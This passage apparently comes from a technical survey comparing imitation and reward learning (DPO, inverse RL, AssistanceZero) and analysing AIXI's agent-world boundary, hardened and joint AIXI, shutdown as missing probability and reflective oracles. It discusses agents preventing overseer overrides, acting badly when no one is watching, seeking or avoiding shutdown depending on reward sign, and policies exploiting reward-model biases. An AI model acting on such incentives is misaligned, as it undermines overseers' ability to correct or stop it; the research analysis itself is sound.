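The experiment does not show that imitation works without reward, because the best examples came mostly from a model that had already learned from reward, and the team used the known answers to pick out correct solutions. The scores also partly reflect formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, imitating the larger model alone gave a score of 1.1 per cent. Guessing would do far better, so the model was probably giving answers in a form the marking program could not read. Reinforcement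 learning raised the score on this test from 9.2 to 45.7 per cent, which accounts for about three points of its ten-point average gain.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites mixed results on whether imitation generalises and suggests that poor generalisation may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit of imitation. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to narrow the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in models that handle images, by filtering the training examples.

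### Putting the reward inside the policy

People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either, so training on comparisons can take a model beyond its demonstrators' ability. Comparisons also help where demonstrators are often wrong. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should know about but should not repeat in half of its answers on the subject.

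The usual way to use comparisons has two stages, which are to fit a reward to people's choices and then to apply reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does this in one. Let x be a prompt, y an answer and π_ref the model before this training. Two-stage training looks for the policy π that maximises

expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward and β sets how strongly the Kullback–Leibler penalty holds π close to π_ref. The exact solution multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

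π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over all possible answers, which is too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · ln Z(x)

In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of such choices, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Both rewards contain the same term β · ln Z(x), so it cancels:

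P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · ln[π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β · ln[π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)])

The formula no longer contains the reward, so training can adjust π directly until it gives a high probability to the choices people made. Suppose the old model was equally likely to give A and B, and people prefer A 80 per cent of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. The new policy should then make A four times as likely as B if β = 1, and sixteen times as likely if β = 0.5.

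DPO therefore uses a one-step procedure but keeps the assumptions of the two-step view. One can recover the reward from the trained policy, apart from a constant for each prompt. DPO also still relies on a model of how people choose, so uneven attention of the kind Xing describes would distort it too.

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as two-stage training in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Two-stage training has done better in most later comparisons.

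### When judging is easier than doing

In theory, training a separate reward model should not help. A reward model cannot contain more information about people than the comparisons it learned from, and a model's own answers add none. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that training with a reward model and training directly on the comparisons have the same best solution if optimisation is exact and the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards.

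They then looked for a difference in practice, using Pythia models that write summaries. Both methods used the same starting model, human comparisons and training algorithm, DPO. The one-stage version applied DPO directly to the comparisons. The two-stage version first fitted a reward model to them, then had the policy write 25 new summaries of each text, ranked these with the reward model, and applied DPO to the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage version had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether the team used all the comparisons or only a small fraction.

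The amount of practice did not explain this, since nearly tripling the number of texts barely improved the result. Swamy and colleagues argue that the cause is that judging can be simpler than doing. Checking a route through a maze means confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding the way out from anywhere means knowing the right turn at every junction. If a network can learn a simple judge from fewer examples than a complicated policy, two-stage training has an easier search, because it has to consider only the policies that are best according to some simple judge. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

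If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as doing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When the task was to write a two-word summary, the reward model added at most about one percentage point. In the other test, the score was the word overlap with one particular human-written summary. A judge would have to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could write it out. The reward model brought no improvement there. They say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against its rivals, but it alone predicted when the effect would disappear.

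In the two-stage version, the policy has a separate judge and also practises on its own answers. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested the judge without the practice. They found that a separate preference model judged new answers more accurately than the one implicit in a DPO policy, and then trained a policy on the separate model's estimated probabilities for the original pairs, without any new answers. This did about as well as repeated rounds of practice and took about 42 per cent less training time, so much of the benefit seems to come from the judge.

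A separate reward model can also mislead the policy. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of training across languages, DPO on a fixed dataset clearly beat a version in which an outside reward model kept scoring the policy's latest answers. The paper attributes this to the policy learning to exploit the reward model's biases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that the better choice between the two approaches depends on how much data there is, what the models can express and how wrong their assumptions are. *DDO-RM* (2026) notes that the theoretical results in favour of a separate reward are stylised and do not hold for every class of rewards and policies.

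### A reward inferred from demonstrations

Comparisons already show which answers are worse, so a closer test of the two views would give both methods only demonstrations. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, came close to this with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A larger model, GPT-5.1, wrote the demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The inferred reward came from a simple classifier trained to tell the demonstrations from the small model's own answers by eight features, including length, topic and ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The more an answer resembled a demonstration, the higher its reward.

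Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the results with the original model's answers. Leaving out ties, each method won this often:

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on the inferred reward | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then the inferred reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | not tested |

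The inferred reward did better than imitation when there were few examples, and imitation did better when there were many. This fits the idea that a simple reward takes less data to learn. With 4,000 demonstrations, using both in turn did best. A reward that averaged the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings lowered the fine-tuned model's win rate to 73.8 per cent, so the demonstrations contained something that the designers' chosen reward left out. The inferred reward had an unfair advantage, because the ratings came from a third model and added information that the imitator never received.

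### An assistance game against imitation

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two approaches in the Minecraft building task, where an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. Their imitator first learned to predict a builder's actions from 10,000 simulated games. It then learned to copy what an experienced player did as the assistant in nine recorded games. The other assistant, AssistanceZero, played an assistance game, in which the assistant and the builder share a reward that only the builder knows. Its network predicted the finished house and the builder's next action, and a tree search used these predictions to plan.

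With a simulated builder, the results were:

| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts builders only | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also copies a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses with each kind of help, without knowing which they had. On a five-point helpfulness scale, they rated the imitator 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and a human expert 4.0. Several praised how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one misplaced block, it would remove others like it.

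The imitator was meant to copy a skilled human assistant, and a perfect copy would presumably have scored about 4.0 and beaten AssistanceZero. The imitator scored low because it could learn only a little from nine games. AssistanceZero, by contrast, could practise on simulated builders, and in training it received the correct reward for every block. The experiment is good evidence that planning for an uncertain goal can make up for scarce demonstrations, but it provides little evidence of how well imitation could perform with plenty of them.

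A reward alone was not enough. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that does not plan, built none of the house when used in its basic form and 7 per cent at best. AssistanceZero needed planning to find a good policy but not to carry it out, since after training it did just as well with its search switched off.

The simulated builders show that an imitator can also perform worse than the people it imitates. A network trained to imitate 18 recorded games predicted people's next actions better than any other model, but in ten minutes it finished only 41 per cent of a house, compared with 80 per cent for people. Small errors probably accumulated, since each one leads to a position less like those in the examples. Builders trained only on reward finished almost the whole house but predicted people's actions badly. A combined model searched for reward among the moves that the imitator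 rated as likely. It finished 75 per cent of the house and predicted people's actions almost as well as the imitator.

### Doing better than the teachers

The chess player described earlier finds the best move half the time and otherwise picks one of ten others at random. An imitator that samples its moves from these probabilities plays no better than the player, but one that always picks the most likely move plays the best move every time. Sampling at a temperature T between 0 and 1, which means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, gives results in between. At T = 0.5, the best move's probability rises from 50 to about 91 per cent.

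Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a network on records of chess games and found that it could sometimes outplay everyone in the data. They proved that low-temperature sampling can have this effect. It works like a vote, in which the players make different mistakes and so the right move gets the most votes. It fails when most players make the same mistake, because that mistake is then the most likely move.

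*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two further ways for an imitator to surpass its sources. The imitator can follow different experts on different subjects, if those experts mostly keep to what they know. It can also combine skills that no single expert has, if the examples are varied enough and some of them show such combinations. The paper does not cover the discovery of entirely new skills. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) had their system estimate how skilled each demonstrator was in each situation and learn mainly from the better ones. The resulting policy could outperform the best demonstrator, and the method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, which included robot control and chess.

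Low-temperature sampling treats unusual behaviour as a mistake. That is reasonable in chess, but a commuter who takes the bus seven days in ten and walks the other three may just like to walk sometimes, and a low-temperature imitation of this person would nearly always take the bus. To improve on people, an imitator has to be told, or assume, which of their variations are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a value learner, which needs the same information, cannot get it from observation.

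To find a method that none of its teachers used, a system generally has to try things and see what works. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei says that developers normally use imitation until a model succeeds some of the time, and then train it on its own attempts, because its strengths differ from people's.

### From networks to ideal agents

The gap between judging and doing largely disappears for a universal mixture. A program can contain both a reward and a procedure that searches for the actions that maximise it. If the reward takes 100 bits and the search procedure 50, the best policy takes at most about 150 bits, however long the search runs. An ideal imitator could therefore learn from a perfect expert almost as easily as an ideal value learner could learn the expert's reward. Swamy and colleagues likewise expect the gap to vanish with unlimited data. So the success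 of separate rewards in finite networks is not evidence against universal imitation. Ortega's corollary that an ideal agent can learn any computable pattern also does not guarantee that a network can.

Learning over long periods may separate the two even further. A person who works on a problem for a year learns along the way, so imitating that person means imitating the learning too. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes argues that a network with fixed weights cannot do this. He imagines a language model whose training data contain no linear algebra, and which is then given textbooks on the subject in its prompt. He predicts that it could not build on them, because it would have to make sense of many interlocking concepts afresh for every word it wrote. A commenter replied that the model could build up its understanding in stages by writing explanations for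 itself. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook material. Nobody has run the experiment. A universal mixture would not have this difficulty, because its hypotheses include every program that learns.

Most of these experiments also start with a correct reward, though inferring one is the hardest part of the two-step view. Chu and colleagues could check whether an expression equalled 24, Hou and colleagues had the answers to their problems, and AssistanceZero trained on houses whose plans the designers knew. The results show what a model can do with a correct reward, but not whether anyone can infer one from the behaviour of fallible people.

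The success of the strongest models does not settle the matter either. Swamy and colleagues observed in 2025 that the developers of these models almost always train a reward model and then apply reinforcement learning. They do this to networks that have already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so when such a model does something no person has done, either the human writing or the reinforcement learning might explain it.

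## What AIXI's separation of agent and world leaves out

An agent will run on hardware that people can open, damage or switch off, whether it learns from a reward or from examples. AIXI's definition leaves this out because it places the agent outside its world.

### Actions as free inputs

A complete probability distribution over a history has one factor for each action and one for each percept:

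p(a₁) · p(e₁ | a₁) · p(a₂ | a₁e₁) · p(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

AIXI's hypotheses contain only the percept factors. Its planning formula takes a maximum over future actions instead of using their probabilities, so AIXI assumes that it will make the best choice at every later step. Wyeth says that AIXI plans its own decisions rather than predicting them.

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, pictures a wall between the agent and the world. Solomonoff's predictor receives data through one slit in the wall, Hutter added a second slit for sending out actions, and nothing else gets through. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such a dualistic agent Alexei and an embedded one Emmy.

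Separating the agent from the world does make it easy to define what would follow from a different action, because AIXI can run each environment program with that action as its input. But a deterministic agent inside a deterministic world will only ever take one action, and Soares notes that it is not well understood what it means to ask what another would have led to.

### Which overseers AIXI can model

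A supervisor is part of AIXI's environment, so AIXI can model one as well as it can model anything else. If a guard stops the machine whenever it comes within a metre of a door, some program in the mixture contains that rule, and AIXI can learn it from experience. It can learn far more complicated human habits too, if a program could reproduce them. AIXI can also learn about the machine it runs on, for instance that pulling out a certain cable makes the picture go dark.

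AIXI cannot represent a cable whose removal would change its decisions. Each of its hypotheses takes the next action as given, so none can predict that the agent will choose badly after the cable is removed.

AIXI also has no exact model of an overseer who works out in advance what AIXI will do. If the overseer locks a door whenever AIXI would try to open it, AIXI can learn only approximations, such as that the door is usually locked. It lacks a grain of truth, as it does in a world with a second AIXI.

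Limiting the agent's computing power does not remove the problem. Soares considers a predictor that runs only programs up to a certain length, each for a limited number of steps between observations. Running all of the roughly one million 20-bit programs for 1,000 steps each takes about a billion steps per observation. A program that simulates a world containing the predictor would need at least that many steps, but each program gets only 1,000, so the predictor gives every such world a probability of zero.

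*The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between a critic of AIXI and an imaginary defender. The critic points out that two identical AIXI agents could not learn about themselves by watching each other, because AIXI has no hypothesis in which it is the same kind of thing as the agent it is watching. A person who sees a head injury change someone's character, by contrast, knows that the same could happen to them.

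### The anvil

A standard illustration is a robot that drops an anvil on its own head to see what will happen. Suppose an approximation of AIXI controls the robot from a computer in a metal case. To evaluate dropping the anvil on the case, the approximation averages its hypotheses' predictions of what it would perceive afterward. All its past percepts came from working sensors, and the shortest programs that fit them mostly keep producing pictures after the anvil falls. A few may predict a large reward. If ordinary work brings little reward, dropping the anvil can have the higher expected reward.

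The defender in the dialogue suggests lowering the reward whenever the robot starts to lift the anvil. The critic replies that this teaches the robot to predict what its trainers consider deadly, so it would ignore dangers they fail to notice. Small, temporary punishments also do not teach it to expect a permanent loss. And the robot may work out that it is punished only when someone is there to press a button, and try again when no one is.

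A false view of oneself need not be fatal. People who believed that the soul survives the body have still mostly avoided lethal dangers such as falling anvils. To do the same, AIXI only has to predict that rewards will be low after the anvil falls. The critic accepts that a predictor that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 will predict that the sequence reaches zero, but doubts that an agent's experience just before a fatal accident would follow such a regular pattern.

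Whether the robot drops the anvil therefore depends on its experience. If people have damaged its sensors one at a time and its rewards have fallen each time, it has good evidence against dropping the anvil. This evidence does not help with damage that leaves the sensors working but changes the robot's choices.

### A box that detects heat

Soares designed the Heating Up game to show that some situations do not fit AIXI's framework at all. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. A thermometer in the box detects heat from the agent's computer. If the computer gets too hot, the box destroys the prizes.

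An environment in AIXI's sense determines percepts from the history of actions and percepts. In this game, two agents could send the same signal to crack the box, but one would get ten prizes and the other none, because one already had the answer stored and the other had to calculate it. Soares concludes that no environment program captures the game.

Wyeth thinks the example is not very good. If an approximation of AIXI controls which calculations its hardware runs, it will learn their effects, including heat. If it doesn't control them, the game is rather unfair to it, but with some experience of similar situations it can still predict that it will heat up. In a 2015 comment on So8res's post *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models*, a reader made a similar point by asking why the computer could not have sensors for its own heat.

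The objection seems right about prediction. An agent with a fixed method does the same calculation whenever it has the same history, so it can learn to predict the heat it gives off. Soares is still right that AIXI cannot decide to think less, because its actions are signals to the world and its definition fixes the calculation that produces them.

Wyeth proposes a version that does cause trouble, in which the heat makes the agent's hardware fail, so the agent takes actions it did not intend.

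### A robot in a radioactive room

In one example, a robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, and the radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its computer. Wyeth credits a simpler form of this example to Samuel Alexander.

Suppose that cleaning a room earns 1, smashing the equipment in it earns 0, and working outside earns 0.3. In one room, radiation turns nine out of ten decisions to clean into smashing. After ten visits, AIXI's history records that it smashed things nine times, earning 0 each time, and cleaned once, earning 1. AIXI correctly concludes that smashing earns 0 and cleaning earns 1, and no later visit contradicts this. Because it plans to clean, it values the next visit at 1, although the visit is worth only 0.1. It therefore goes back every time instead of working outside.

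Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI, that solves this problem. At every step it recalculates what it would have chosen after each past percept and uses these choices in place of the recorded actions. If its percepts include a view of its own body, then in the new history it chose to clean on all ten visits and saw itself smash things on nine of them. It learns that deciding to clean in that room usually leads to smashing, so it values another visit at 0.1 and stays outside.

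The variant works because it treats the corruption of the agent's choices as part of the environment. Let f be the process that alters those choices. A corrupted hardened AIXI receives any sequence of percepts with the same probability as an uncorrupted AIXI would in an environment with f built in. If f is computable, that environment is one of AIXI's ordinary hypotheses.

Hardened AIXI could also learn to avoid the anvil if engineers first interfered with its computer in small, harmless ways while it watched. Since the interference follows the laws of physics, the agent could infer that crushing the computer would permanently corrupt its actions. It would still not represent its decisions as the product of a physical machine, and it would learn about corruption only from cases it survived and could observe. A real machine would also choose less well than ideal AIXI, so it might class its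 earlier mistakes as corruption and seek more and more computing power to correct them.

An overseer who overrides the agent's choices is also a process of this kind. Ordinary AIXI records the overseer's action as its own and never expects another override, so the override gives it no reason to interfere with the overseer. Hardened AIXI learns that overrides happen, so it has a reason to prevent them if they reduce its reward. A better model of its own decisions therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent easier to oversee.

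### Shutdown as missing probability

AIXI can represent one event that befalls the agent itself, which is that its percepts stop. Because some programs in the universal mixture stop printing, the probabilities of all the possible next percepts can add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies at that step:

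chance of death = 1 − Σ(e) ν(e | history, a)

If an action can lead to two percepts, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, the remaining 0.2 is the chance of death, meaning that no percept arrives. The agent then has no further history to respond to, so it takes no further actions. This describes a permanent shutdown as well as an accident.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent maximising expected reward acts as if death led to a state in which it received a reward of 0 forever. The zero comes from the formula for expected reward rather than from a designer's choice, because a future that does not occur adds nothing to the sum.

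What the agent does then depends on the sign of the rewards. Suppose it expects 0.4 per step for the next ten steps, or 4 in total, and could switch itself off instead. Switching off is worth 0, so it keeps going. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, keeping going is worth −6 and switching off is still worth 0, so the agent switches itself off. In most models of reinforcement learning, the subtraction would change nothing, because every option would lose the same amount. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death if rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are always negative.

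They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to find out how. They also warn that such an agent would be hazardous and would need a safe way to destroy itself. The agent would also work only until it found a way to stop. Overseers would usually prefer an agent that was indifferent between continuing and stopping, which under this formula would require its expected future reward to be exactly zero.

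AIXI does not know its environment and can badly underestimate its risk of death. Suppose each step carries a 10 per cent risk of death, and AIXI's mixture also contains a safe environment that gives the same percepts without the risk. Each time the agent survives, the odds in favour of the safe environment are multiplied by 1/0.9. After 22 steps they are about ten times as high as at the start, and after 44 about a hundred times. Only the agent's death would be evidence against the safe environment, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of dying at the next step tends to zero along the path it takes, whatever the true risk.

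AIXI becomes falsely confident only about risks it has taken and survived, such as working under an unreliable power supply. If it has never jumped off a cliff, the environment where jumping is fatal and the one where it isn't have predicted its percepts equally well, so their relative odds haven't changed and AIXI can still believe that jumping is fatal.

These results correct part of *The Problem with AIXI*. The defender there proposes adding halting programs to AIXI's hypotheses so that it can represent death, but the universal mixture already contains them. The critic replies that a program that fits the past and then halts will be longer than one that fits the past and continues. The agent's vanishing estimate of danger gives this reply some support, at least for risks that the agent has survived.

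Missing probability also describes very little of what can happen to a machine. It cannot describe damage that changes how the agent acts without stopping it, as in the radioactive room. As *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* argues, it may not represent death at all.

### Applying induction to the whole history

Pyinya blames AIXI for adding a boundary between agent and world to a theory of induction that had none. If that is right, applying Solomonoff's predictor to the whole history, including actions, could remove the boundary. Wyeth writes that he once convinced himself he had solved the problem this way.

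The critic in *The Problem with AIXI* disagrees, arguing that Solomonoff induction itself assumes a predictor outside the programs it considers. Each side is partly right. The universal mixture is defined over strings of symbols, which need not be divided into actions and percepts. But once the string includes the actions of an incomputable agent like AIXI, no hypothesis in the mixture matches the process that produces it. The mixture then lacks a grain of truth, so the agent is still outside what the hypotheses can describe.

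Wyeth and Hutter studied the simplest agent of this type, which they call joint AIXI. It has a joint model, a single universal mixture ξ over strings of actions and percepts together, and it predicts each percept by

ξ(e | history, a) = ξ(history, a, e) / ξ(history, a)

Joint AIXI then plans as AIXI does, except that its own actions change the weights of its hypotheses. Suppose a robot is about to open a door and has two equally weighted hypotheses. In one, there is no fire behind the door and robots like this one open it 90 per cent of the time. In the other, there is a fire and they open it 10 per cent of the time. AIXI puts the chance of fire at 50 per cent whatever it does, whereas Joint AIXI puts it at 10 per cent if it opens the door.

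This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. The reasoning is sound if the robot's inclinations carry information, for example because the manufacturer installs more cautious software in robots for dangerous buildings. Otherwise it is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

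### A world that only copies

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in one of the simplest possible environments, where the agent sends 0 or 1 and the environment returns the same digit as the reward. They show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never converges on this rule.

The proof uses a theorem from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011). They consider an adversary who chooses the actions while watching a computer approximate the mixture from below. Whenever the programs found so far give more than 2^−n of weight to some continuation, the adversary picks the opposite digit. Each such choice removes at least 2^−n of weight, so the process has to end. When it ends, the programs that go on to print anything have a combined weight of at most 2^(1−n).

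The adversary's string is still fairly simple, because a short program that is given n can follow the same procedure to print it. If describing n = 100 takes 20 bits, then among the programs that fit the string, those that print anything further hold only 2^−79 of the weight, up to a constant factor. Lattimore and colleagues join such strings for larger and larger n, and repeat each digit so that every percept copies the action before it. On the resulting sequence, the probability of the correct percept keeps falling short of 1 by more than some fixed amount.

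The lost probability goes missing, rather than to the wrong digit, because so much of the mixture's weight is on programs that stop. If missing probability is interpreted as the probability of death, joint AIXI would repeatedly assign a substantial probability to dying in a world that does nothing but copy. In the same world, AIXI's estimate of that probability tends to zero, whatever actions it takes.

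Dominance fails as well. The probability AIXI's mixture gives to a run of correct copies never falls below the starting weight of the copying rule, whereas the probability joint AIXI gives to the adversary's sequence tends to zero. The argument that bounds AIXI's total prediction error relies on dominance, so it doesn't apply to joint AIXI.

### What normalisation repairs

Solomonoff used a simple repair, which divides the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum for all of them so that they add up to one. If the mixture gives the correct percept a probability of 0.5 and the wrong one 0.001, with the remaining 0.499 missing, the repair raises the correct percept's probability to about 0.998.

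Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised mixture eventually predicts any computable pattern in a sequence, even when the rest of the sequence follows no rule. Wyeth and Hutter apply this to agents. In a deterministic environment from AIXI's class, the normalised joint mixture's probability for the correct percept tends to 1, whatever actions the agent takes.

The 2011 proof relied on an unpublished result that Lattimore and colleagues knew from private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version and proved the main case in a different way, which also showed how fast the errors shrink. They found that treating actions as inputs has a real advantage. For a computable rule from inputs to outputs, such as copying, the comparison is:

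| | Actions as inputs, as in AIXI | Joint mixture, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Error on each output | Tends to zero | Tends to zero |
| Total error, for a 100-bit rule | At most about 69 | Can be infinite |
| Total of squared errors, for a 100-bit rule | At most about 69 | Finite, with a proved limit of the order of 10^68 |

For example, an error of 1/n at step n shrinks to zero, and the squared errors add up to less than 1.65, but the errors themselves have an infinite sum. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether the enormous bound for general patterns can be lowered, though they prove a much smaller one for rules that a program can compute within a fixed time limit.

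If the total is infinite, a predictor can become almost certain that a pattern will hold tomorrow and still be certain that it will fail some day. They give the example of whether the sun will always rise. This could matter when joint AIXI compares plans with distant rewards. The sequences that cause it are very unusual. None is computable, and any computable random process, such as tossing a coin for each action, produces one with probability zero.

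Normalisation also has a drawback that the convergence theorem does not cover. It makes the probabilities add up to one, so the agent can no longer represent its own death as missing probability, as AIXI does. A designer would have to add an explicit shutdown signal and choose its value.

### The actions the agent would really take

In all these results an adversary chooses the actions, but joint AIXI chooses its own, to earn reward. In the copying world the best policy is to send 1 every time. If the agent settles on this policy, its history becomes a computable sequence, and even the mixture without normalisation will learn to predict it. The failure that Wyeth and Hutter prove therefore seems unlikely to occur in their own example. They have not ruled it out in general, because joint AIXI's policy is incomputable too, and nobody has shown that it never produces the harmful sequences. They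 also suspect that normalisation is not enough in stochastic environments, but have not settled the question.

Even perfect prediction of percepts would not save the robot in the radioactive room. Joint AIXI assigns a probability to each of its own future actions but uses those probabilities only as evidence about the world. When it plans, it still takes the maximum at every later step, as if it were certain to carry out its plan. An agent that can doubt its own future behaviour needs a different planning rule as well as a different mixture.

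Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture that keeps the joint hypotheses and restores dominance. Only percepts change its weights, as with Ortega's imitator. This mixture can learn any environment that AIXI can, but it learns nothing from the agent's own actions, so it doesn't learn how the agent tends to behave. Reflective oracles can avoid this limitation because they allow the hypotheses to include the agent's own policy, so its actions don't have to be treated as an adversary's.

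### ACI without the barrier

Pyinya's first model of ACI kept the boundary between agent and world. *ACI#6* presents general ACI, a version that drops this boundary and starts without actions, percepts or choices. Its basic quantity is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the state of one thing gives about the state of another. The two things can be any parts of the world, even overlapping ones.

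The post uses "memory" for information that a thing's present state carries about something's past, and "prophecy" for information it carries about something's future. Suppose a thermostat has four equally likely settings, and in an hour the room will reach whichever one is set. The current setting holds two bits of prophecy about the room's temperature in an hour. So does a forecaster's note that correctly names that temperature. General ACI deliberately does not distinguish controlling the future from predicting it.

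*ACI#6* defines autonomy as the prophecy a thing has about its own future, and death as the permanent loss of autonomy. Unlike missing probability, this definition allows for degrees, so it could describe partial damage to a machine that keeps running. But it also applies to things that are not agents. A gravestone inscribed with one of 1,024 equally likely names holds ten bits of information about its own future for centuries. *ACI#6* accepts that the standard for autonomy depends on which kind of information one is interested in, but gives no rule for choosing that kind.

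In the post, Pyinya also explains why an agent might come to see itself as separate from the world. An observer notices that other objects sometimes reach 1,000 kelvin but that its own body never has. It infers that special rules govern the region around it, and calls them goals or emotions. Pyinya attributes this to survivorship bias, since an observer whose body got that hot would not survive to remember it. Martin and colleagues found AIXI subject to the same bias, but AIXI concludes that the world is safe, whereas Pyinya's observer concludes that it has a drive to stay safe.

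*ACI#6* describes agents from the outside and does not address what they should do. It contains no rule for choosing actions, no weights for hypotheses and no theorem about learning. Mutual information also depends on a probability distribution over the states of the world, which the post does not supply. The post does not carry over ACI's principle of acting as the examples of right behaviour do. An embedded imitator would need a way to tell which events are its own actions and which are examples, and general ACI does not yet define one. Joint AIXI is defined exactly enough for Wyeth and Hutter to prove where its learning can fail, but general ACI makes no claim about learning that could be tested this way.

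## Agents that model themselves and their overseers as part of the world

None of AIXI's hypotheses contains AIXI itself, so it has no exact model of an overseer who works out in advance what AIXI will do. Widening the class of hypotheses to include the agent is hard, because an agent that picks the best response to everything in a class of programs is usually too complex to belong to that class.

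### Why predicting a predictor is hard

If a guard runs a copy of a robot's program to see whether the robot will try a door, while the robot runs a copy of the guard's program to see whether the door will be locked, each simulation contains the other and neither finishes. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano point out that no program can predict the output of every program, whether by simulation or a cleverer method. If one could, someone could use it to write a program that predicts its own output and returns the opposite.

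The same difficulty arises when players who learn play matching pennies. Each player shows one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match and the second if they differ. If both players were deterministic programs from the same list, and each could learn to predict every program on that list, both would eventually win every round, which is impossible.

A standard way to make programs more powerful is to give them an oracle, an imaginary device that solves problems no ordinary program can solve. The best-known oracle determines whether a given program will ever halt, but only for programs that don't use the oracle. Answering the same question about programs that do use it takes a stronger oracle, and so on without end. An agent built this way can therefore predict only things weaker than itself.

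### How reflective oracles avoid the paradox

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult that same oracle. The programs may toss coins, so each possible output has a probability. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, will output α with a probability above a given number p. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

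The paradox disappears because the oracle may answer randomly when the probability is exactly ½. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output α with a probability above ½, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output α, so the answer would be wrong. If the oracle answered yes 70 per cent of the time, the program would output α only 30 per cent of the time, so the oracle should always have answered no. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes half the time. The program then outputs α with a probability of exactly ½, so the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

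The oracle also handles programs that may run forever. If a program outputs α with probability 0.5, outputs β with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must answer as if α had some fixed probability between 0.5 and 0.7 and β had the rest. The oracle's probabilities for each program's outputs therefore add up to one, so the missing probability that misled joint AIXI cannot arise. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that an oracle with these properties exists.

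A program can use the oracle to find a probability by repeated halving. Ten questions narrow it down to an interval of width 1/1,024, and the program in question never has to run. The oracle can also choose the better of two actions. If the actions' values V(α) and V(β) lie between 0 and 1, one can write a program that outputs α with probability

½ · [V(α) − V(β) + 1]

and ask whether this is above ½. With values of 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the oracle may give either answer, which does no harm because both actions are best. Ties were what made AIXI's choices so hard to compute, but here the agent doesn't need to know that there is a tie. The whole planner is then a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class of programs it plans for.

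### Agents that contain one another

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this construction in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states the result for agents that average over all environments that a program with access to the oracle can compute. Such an agent has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

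*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, completed the solution to the grain of truth problem in Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, where Bayesian players repeat a known game and see each other's moves. Kalai and Lehrer had proved in 1993 that players with a grain of truth eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, but only small classes of strategies were known to satisfy the condition. The new class contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class.

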